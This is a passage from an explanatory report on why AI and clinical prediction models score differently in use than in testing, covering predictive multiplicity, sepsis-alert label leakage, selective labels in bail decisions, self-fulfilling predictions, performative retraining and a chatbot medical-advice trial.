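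More recent work found that the random seed can have a large effect when developers adapt an existing model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six seeds to adapt a speech-recognition system built on a language model. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the version that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. All six started from the same parameters, so the differences came only from the order of the training data and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

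### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Two models can differ on the ordinary test set itself and still have the same score, if they make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give two ways to measure it. Let *h*₀ be the model that the developers would release, and let *S* be the set of models whose error rate is at most ε above that of *h*₀. Then

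$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the two models disagree about person *i* and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose answers would change if the developers replaced *h*₀ with one other model.

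Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The heart-sound program has an error rate of 17%, so an equally accurate program could disagree with it on up to 34% of patients. Two models with error rates of 2% could disagree on at most 4%. Multiplicity is therefore mainly a problem where outcomes are hard to predict, as with crime.

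Marx and colleagues studied simple linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The best model for that dataset was wrong about a third of the time. Replacing it with a model whose error rate was one percentage point higher could change the predictions for 17% of people, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one model within that margin. This second figure, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates. It can also differ by race. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

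These figures are worst cases, because the researchers searched deliberately for models that disagreed. When they trained 1,100 models by varying one ordinary setting, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A typical developer's choices may therefore affect far fewer than 44% of people, although a routine check will also miss some of the alternative models.

Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer for everyone and still estimate different risks for the same person. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one of two such models puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. With a threshold of 50%, both would classify this person as low risk. If a court lowered the threshold to 25%, the person's classification would depend on which model the court had bought.

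### Rerunning the evaluation under other choices

A developer can find out how much the choices matter by changing them and repeating the evaluation. Psychologists invented this method, multiverse analysis, after many published findings failed to replicate. An analyst lists the decisions and the options for each, runs every combination, and reports the whole distribution of results.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to models that predict from US census data whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, including which groups to leave out of the training data, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to train and where to set the cutoff. This gave 61,440 systems. For each one they measured accuracy and the "equalized odds difference", a measure of unfairness. It is the larger of two gaps between racial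 groups, one in the true positive rate and the other in the false positive rate. A value of 0 means equal treatment by this measure, and 1 is the worst possible value.

The unfairness measure ranged from 0 to 1 across the systems, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The correlation between the two was only 0.19, so reporting accuracy alone would reveal very little about fairness. Developers don't usually discuss the most influential decisions. How they balanced the random split between training and test data accounted for 37.5% of the variation in unfairness, and the interaction between that choice and the cutoff accounted for another 31.3%.

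In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated each model. They could compare white people with everyone else or compare every racial group separately, keep or drop small groups, and use all the test data or a subset such as Los Angeles. Combining these choices gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest unfairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another, so a dishonest vendor could choose an evaluation that made a discriminatory model look fair.

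The spread probably overstates how much reasonable evaluators would disagree. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and a few people in a group that small can move the measure from one extreme to the other. Some of the 28 evaluations also drop minority groups, which the researchers strongly discourage, and a multiverse analysis is less informative when it includes options that are hard to defend.

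A random 1% of the 61,440 systems, about 614, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost exactly, though the ranking of the unimportant ones was poor. A developer can therefore use a small sample to find the few choices that need careful testing. Even 614 training runs would be too many for a very large model, but developers can still vary the prompt, the threshold and the evaluation without retraining.

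### Choices that change only how people meet the output

A thorough enough test can detect the effects of seeds, architectures and training data, which alter the model, but not the effects of an alert's wording and timing, which alter nothing the test measures. Suppose the joint sensitivity of 65% calculated earlier for doctor and program holds when the advice appears during the examination. If the same advice arrives in a weekly list, and doctors act on only 45% of the correct flags instead of 75%, the joint sensitivity drops to 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 41%, although the program's own sensitivity is still 80%.

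Lowering the program's threshold for flagging a case changes its sensitivity and specificity, and developers can calculate both from the existing test results. It also produces more false alarms, which may change how doctors respond to each flag. The test results contain no information about that change in doctors' responses.

Developers also choose how to divide the work between the person and the system. The same lane-detecting software can sound a warning or turn the steering wheel. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) calls this division the human-AI architecture and uses a computer simulation to isolate its effect. In the simulation, an unmanned vehicle must cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone films the road ahead, and either a person or an AI system judges whether it is clear. The AI is fast but its accuracy varies greatly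 with the terrain, while the person is slower and more consistent.

An earlier set of slides, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, gives numbers for a simple version. The AI needs 1 minute to judge a road and the person needs 30. In the mixed arrangement, the AI judges first, a human approver spends 5 minutes considering the AI's confidence, and the person analyses the footage again if the AI is at most 50% sure.

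| Who judges the roads | Average crossing time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI with human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Person alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

Adding the approver adds 26 minutes and avoids the mines, and the work still takes less than half the time a person would need alone. The AI judges roads equally well in the first two rows, so a test of the AI alone would give both arrangements the same score.

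The 2025 version compared many more arrangements. In one, the AI overrides the person's judgement only when it disagrees and is much more confident. In another, the person can veto the AI's choice of route but doesn't have to act. Changing the arrangement alone significantly affected the results, as did changing the environment, and the two interacted. Enlarging the map while keeping the mines just as dense greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. Some combinations performed outside the range between the person alone and the AI alone, so testers cannot assume that a mixed system will fall within it.

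The simulation uses formulas to represent people. One simulated approver trusts the AI a little more after each correct judgement and much less after hitting a mine, but real soldiers may not behave this way. The results show that the arrangement can matter a great deal, but they don't establish which arrangement is best in a minefield. Singh's doctoral dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. This is sensible because testing every arrangement with people would be too expensive.

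### Stress tests, ranges and frozen designs

Stress tests are the most direct remedy for underspecification, but testers have to anticipate the conditions that matter. D'Amour and colleagues also trained models to read retinal photographs, and the models performed differently from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Testers who used only images from the familiar cameras would have missed this difference. Developers who use a stress test to pick the best of 50 copies also need fresh data for an unbiased estimate of its performance, as they would after reusing any other test set.

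Another remedy is to publish a range of scores. Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as test error, so that the people affected can contest the choice of model. Current practice often falls well short of this. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, of which more than half potentially misused random seeds and 24 used only one seed. The more careful *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) fixes three equivalent prompt templates in advance and requires conclusions to hold when the analysis takes all three into account, not just under the most favourable one. It also counts unreadable answers as wrong, so a model cannot gain by producing them.

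Researchers who compare training methods need the range of scores across random seeds, because a difference smaller than that range may be luck. A hospital buys one model trained with one seed, so that model's score on local patients is more useful to it than the range. The range matters again when the vendor retrains the model, because the new version could score anywhere within it.

Developers can also freeze the design before validation by fixing the model, threshold, prompt and display in writing before anyone sees the results. They then can't try several versions and report the luckiest, and readers know exactly which system the results apply to. Freezing does not make the choices good, so it works best after stress tests and a small multiverse analysis have shown which choices matter.

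A single frozen threshold may also be wrong for some sites. The health systems that used Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Instead of freezing the number, developers can freeze the rule for setting it, such as "catch 60% of last year's cases". No comparable rule exists for the wording and timing of an alert, so the frozen design has to specify both. If a hospital changes them, the test score stays the same but the effect on doctors' decisions is unknown.

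## How human decisions shape the data used to judge a model

A hospital can freeze a model's design, test it on its own recent patients and still get a misleading score, because human decisions helped produce the data. Doctors decide which tests to order, and their orders become inputs to the model. Judges decide whom to release before trial, and courts learn only how the released defendants behave. Once a model is in use, staff act on its output, which changes the outcomes that testers later compare with its predictions.

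### A sepsis alarm that follows the doctors

In outside studies, the first version of Epic's sepsis model fell well short of the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record, including antibiotics, and converts the total into a score. The software recalculates the score several times an hour throughout the patient's stay.

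*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Of the 843 it caught, all but 183 got timely antibiotics anyway, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

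Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, objected to these definitions because clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

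A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs is open to label leakage, meaning that its inputs can reveal what people had already concluded about the case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it early in 80 of them and order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. They also order cultures for 90 of the 900 patients who never develop it. A "model" that outputs 1 if a doctor has ordered a blood culture and 0 otherwise would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no output is the average of the two, would be 0.85, higher than any Epic reported. But a doctor who sees a flag from this model learns only that someone has ordered a blood culture, and the model misses the same 20 patients the doctors missed.

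In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues checked how much of the Epic model's performance came after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that doctors had recognised the problem.

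| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, about 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. The stricter cut-off matters because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered at least one of the four things before the patient met the criteria.

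The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may also have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Leakage therefore probably explains some of the drop, but perhaps less than half, and the rest may reflect how hard sepsis is to predict that early. Either way, the model gave doctors at this hospital almost no useful early warning.

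### What is known of the newer version

Both Michigan studies examined version 1. Version 2 uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum.

In their 2026 study of version 2 at four health systems, Wong and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range of AUROCs fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. When the model caught a case, its typical lead over the doctors' first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems. Leakage of this kind is therefore a much smaller problem in version 2.

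In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. Across 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system, the AUROC was 0.89 under a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The researchers dated the onset of sepsis under this definition from the culture or the antibiotics, so their main analysis already left out nearly all predictions made after an order for either. The AUROC did not fall when they excluded all such predictions, but this offers limited reassurance because so few remained to exclude.

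The lactate test is not used to date the onset of sepsis, so it provides a better check. Before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends partly on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The restricted analysis may therefore have covered sicker patients, who are harder to rank, so leakage may not account for the whole drop in AUROC.

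Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against two other standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting and 0.85 under the one the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition. A hospital that compares two vendors' sepsis models therefore needs to know which definition each vendor used.

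The result also depends on which predictions the testers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. But a doctor does not know when sepsis will begin, so she cannot pick out those eight hours. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

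That 0.62 is lower than other hospitals have found. Counting individual predictions, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve. Those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version.

None of these studies can count a patient as having sepsis if nobody treated it. When hospitals compute Sepsis-3 from their records, the definition requires both a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis every doctor overlooks, the test therefore counts the alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

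### Outcomes that nobody could observe

The overlooked sepsis patient is an example of selective labels, which are outcomes known only for cases in which an earlier human decision made them observable. Researchers usually explain the problem through bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a risk score predicts what the defendant would do if released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that court records show whether a past defendant failed to appear only if a judge released that person. *The selective labels problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg and colleagues, both study bail and shaped the later work.

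Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 600 reoffend before trial. How many would have reoffended if the judges had released everyone? If none of the 400 detained defendants would have, the rate is 120/1,000, or 12%. If all of them would have, it is 520/1,000, or 52%. The records are consistent with any rate in between. In general, if judges release a share *r* of defendants and a share *q* of those released reoffend, then

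$$rq\;\le\;\text{reoffending rate if all were released}\;\le\;rq+(1-r).$$

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, the share detained. A court that collects ten times as many cases will know *r* and *q* more precisely, but the range will be just as wide.

The same uncertainty affects a model's score. Suppose a model labels 300 of the 1,000 defendants high-risk. Judges detained 200 of them and released 100, of whom 40 reoffended. A developer who tests only on released defendants will report that 40% of the high-risk labels are correct. Over all 300, the true figure could be anywhere from 13% (40 of 300) to 80% (240 of 300). The range is this wide because judges detained most of the defendants the model labeled high-risk, which removed the evidence that could have shown the judges' decisions and the model's labels to be wrong.

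To narrow the range, analysts have to assume something about the people in jail.

| Assumption | Reoffending rate if all were released | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% | It cannot |
| Detained defendants would reoffend as often as released ones with the same recorded history | 22.5% | Judges act on things that the records leave out |
| Detained defendants would reoffend between one and two times as often as released ones | 20% to 28% | Nothing in the data supports the factor of two |
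| The court assigns cases to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90% | 18% to 28% | Judges may receive different kinds of case |

To get the 22.5%, suppose half of the 1,000 defendants have previous convictions. Judges release 400 of the 500 without convictions, and 60 of them (15%) reoffend. They release 200 of the 500 with convictions, and 60 of them (30%) reoffend. Applying these rates to all 500 defendants in each group gives 75 + 150 = 225 reoffenders. This calculation assumes that the outcomes are missing at random, given the recorded facts. The assumption fails if, say, a judge detains one man because he threatened a witness in the corridor and releases another because his employer came to vouch for him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for judges who have information that the algorithm doesn't. Its method then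 gives a range, which narrows to a single answer only if the outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap.

Overlap means that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. If judges never release people accused of murder, the data contain no reoffending rate for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that assuming overlap is rarely reasonable. When a case looks easy, all the experts make the same decision, so the alternative never appears in the data. A developer might then have to extrapolate from people accused of assault to people accused of murder.

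The third assumption in the table limits how much the detained and the released can differ. If detained defendants would reoffend at the released rate of 20%, there would be 80 more reoffenders, for a total of 200. At twice that rate, there would be 160 more, for a total of 280. This approach at least makes the guess explicit, and an analyst can try several multipliers to see when the conclusion changes. But it also assumes that judges detain people who are at least as risky as those they release, which is part of what a study of judges is meant to find out.

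Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues, instead used differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge's defendants resemble other judges' defendants, so researchers can use their outcomes to learn about people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Suppose the lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 180 reoffend. If all 1,000 had been released, between 18% and 28% would have reoffended. Random assignment is easier to check than a judge's private reasons, since court rules describe it and researchers can compare the recorded facts of each judge's cases. Even so, a judge who always works weekends may see different defendants, and a lenient judge may set stricter conditions of release, which would change how people behave.

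If doctors come to rely on the heart-sound program and send only flagged patients for an echocardiogram, the practice learns how many flags were correct but not how many diseased patients the program missed. It can no longer calculate the program's sensitivity from its own records.

### A warning that looks wrong because it worked

Using a model also changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital installs a model that predicts death and flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would die. Nobody received the treatment before the model was installed. Doctors now give it to every flagged patient, which halves the number of deaths in that group.

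| | Before doctors used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 85 | 65 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Every measure of the tool's accuracy has got worse because the 20 patients whose lives it helped save count as false alarms. This is a self-defeating prediction, because people act on it and their action prevents what it predicted.

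An analyst who monitors only accuracy would see the same decline if the model had broken down, or if the patients had changed so that fewer were at risk. If the hospital responded by switching the model off, deaths would return to 85 per 1,000. To identify the cause of the decline, the hospital needs to record who received the treatment and compare the number of deaths with the number expected without the model.

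Calibration has the same weakness. The model gave flagged patients a 40% risk of death, and after release 20% of such patients died. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove for a simple setting that a model can be well calibrated both before and after release only if it has made no difference, either because doctors treated the same patients as before or because they changed treatment only for patients on whom it had no effect. If a vendor advertises that predicted and actual risks still match years after installation, doctors may therefore be ignoring the model. The result does not cover models retrained since release.

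### A harmful model that looks accurate

The reverse is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people act on it. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who don't.

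Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the centre treated everyone, 100 patients survived, and growth rate predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 survive and the AUROC is 0.71. Using the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUROC rises because those deaths are in the group that already had the worse prognosis.

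A rise or fall in AUROC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which patients doctors treated before and which they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simple setting.

| Before the model | Whom doctors treat now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treated nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| They treated everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
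| They treated nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| They treated everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The invented model that saved 20 lives belongs in the first row, and the radiotherapy example in the last. Few hospitals could apply the table directly, because it assumes that doctors treated everybody or nobody before the model was introduced, that the model divides patients into only two groups, and that the mix of patients has not changed. But the table shows that a high AUROC after release does not always mean a model is safe. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size.

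Rationing makes this kind of harm more likely, because staff withhold treatment from people with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Staff do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts certain patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Without ECMO, their survival gets worse. If the technology later improves enough to save them, nobody will find out, because the model has created selective labels that include no outcomes for such patients on ECMO.

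A sepsis alert can make its own prediction count as correct without changing the patient's health. It may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders count towards classifying the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results for version 2, since doctors could see its alerts during the study. The effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis did not rise after version 2 was introduced, and the old version had already been sending similar alerts. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the scores hidden.

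### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed what happens when the previous model has influenced those data. They write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises while a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the last model produced:

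$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here *z* is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the error. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that arise from its own use, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

Retraining leads to a single stable model if people's reactions to the predictions are mild enough. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) states the condition as

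$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best parameters, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error. If γ is large and β is small, the model changes little when the data shift.

Of the 100 flagged patients, 40 die if nobody is treated and 20 die if everybody is. Doctors might respond gradually, treating a share of these patients equal to twice the predicted risk. When the model predicts 40%, they treat 80 patients, and 24 of the 100 die. The hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 24%. Doctors then treat only 48 patients, and about 30 of the 100 die. The next predictions are about 30%, 28% and 29%, and they settle at 28.6%. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction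 and outcome, γ and β are both 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.4, because a rise of ten points in predicted risk lowers actual deaths by four points. The condition holds, and each retraining reduces the distance between the prediction and its stable value to 40% of what it was.

Now suppose the hospital has a strict rule to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat everyone and 20 die. The retrained model predicts 20%, so they treat no one and 40 die. The next model predicts 40% again, and the cycle continues for as long as the hospital retrains. Each model is accurate for the period its data came from but wrong for the period in which doctors use it. The condition fails here because a tiny change in predicted risk around 30% changes the treatment of all 100 patients. Fixed thresholds like this are common in medicine.

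*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, even then, a developer who keeps retraining and then picks at random among the resulting models gets a stable mixture, however the data change in response. If the hospital with the strict rule retrained on all its past data each time, its predictions would stay close to 30%. About half the models would lead doctors to treat everyone and the other half to treat no one, and on average 30 of the 100 patients would die.

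Stable predictions do not mean that patients do well. In the gradual example, the stable model correctly predicts that 28.6% of flagged patients will die, but only 20% would die if doctors treated them all. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions influence events, and that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Retraining would also entrench the harm in the radiotherapy example. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, instead of 40%, and the centre would have even more reason not to treat them.

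It is better for the model to predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment. If it predicts that a flagged patient has a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 20% risk with it, both predictions remain true however many patients doctors treat. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models to researchers who want to improve treatment decisions. Estimating both risks from past records again requires assuming, as with bail, that treated and untreated people with the same recorded facts are otherwise alike. Doctors often have unrecorded reasons for treating one patient and not another, so the most reliable estimates come from trials that randomly assign the treatment or access to the model.

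## What people put into the system

In the tests described so far, the model's inputs were already on file. Nurses had made the heart recordings, and hospital software had collected the vital signs and test results. When people use a system, someone has to choose and produce the input on the spot. A doctor decides where to hold the stethoscope, a police officer picks a photograph for a face search, and a patient with a headache types only some of her symptoms into a chatbot.

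Suppose a share *c* of the inputs contain everything the model needs. Then

$$\text{accuracy in use}=c\,A_{complete}+(1-c)\,A_{partial},$$

where the two *A*s are the model's accuracy on complete and partial inputs. With the real heart-sound program's 93% and 57% for a narrowed aortic valve, the result is 75% if half of the doctors record in one position instead of three, even if the patients are exactly those the developers had in mind.

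Developers can estimate the accuracy on partial inputs by deleting parts of the test data, but they need real users to measure *c*. Random deletion may also overestimate that accuracy. Patients often leave out a fact because they don't know it matters, so the missing facts may be the ones that would have changed the answer.

### Twenty operators, five patients

S-Detect for Thyroid is a Samsung program that labels a thyroid lump "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant" from a single frozen ultrasound image. In several earlier studies, very experienced operators took the scans and selected the best images, and the program helped junior doctors interpret them. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had the users do the scanning themselves. At a Copenhagen hospital, 20 operators each scanned the same five patients, with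 each patient assigned to one machine. The operators were eight medical students, three first-year registrars and nine senior registrars who scanned necks every week. They had ten minutes per patient to scan the lump, choose the best frame and run the program.

The program's accuracy averaged 71.3% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Experience did not explain the range. Accuracy averaged 74.4% for the students and 72.2% for the nine senior registrars, even though two experts had rated the registrars' scanning skills much higher. The full range occurred among the senior registrars.

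The results for each patient suggest that chance, rather than skill at scanning, could explain why the program was right more often for some doctors than for others. It was right about two of the patients whoever scanned them. It was right about two other benign lumps in 90% and 55% of scans, and it recognised the only cancer in 15%. If these rates applied equally to every doctor, about one in 26 would score 40% by chance and one in 13 would score 100%, so a group of 20 would quite often include both scores. The trial does show that the same lump can get opposite verdicts from different scans, probably because doctors freeze different slices of it. No doctor scanned the same patient twice, so the trial can't show whether any of them gets reliably better results.

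With only five patients, one of whom had cancer, the trial is also too small to estimate how accurate the program would be in a clinic. A program that always answered "possibly benign" would have scored 80%. But other work supports the finding that the choice of image matters. Edström and colleagues cite studies of the breast version of S-Detect in which the diagnosis changed between two views of the same lump in 11.6% to 18.1% of cases. *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules*, however, reports moderate to strong agreement between operators on most features of a lump, though weak agreement on its shape.

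Developers can sometimes prepare a model for poorer inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a program that reads slides of thyroid cells. On the same 100 slides, its AUROC was 0.978 with images from a scanner and 0.895 with smartphone photographs. Varying the colours of the training images raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. This works when developers know how the inputs will differ and the photograph still contains the information the model needs, but it can't recover a part of the lump that the operator never imaged.

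### From a written case to a conversation

A chatbot user has even more freedom than an ultrasound operator, since she chooses every word. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people use that freedom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

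The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which also searches the web. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

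They also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. The control group's 47% in the table comes from *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* in The Decoder.

| Share of correct answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Condition: model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
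| Condition: user's final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | 47% |
| Course of action: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Course of action: user's final answer | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | No significant difference |

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in about 66% of conversations with people who had the same scenarios in front of them. This 29-point drop occurs before the user has any correct suggestion to accept or reject. In at least another 31% of conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition but the user's final answer did not include one. Command R+ did worst of the three models alone but best in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

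To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. One user given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

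Two GPT-4o users worked from a scenario about bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second wrote that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as the model responding inconsistently to very similar messages, but the first user's omission may explain the difference. A doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly.

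The transcripts also show problems other than users' omissions. In two, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it built its answer around a side issue, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Some users asked narrow questions, for instance whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One user seems to have withheld information deliberately to test the model. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each of these failures is.

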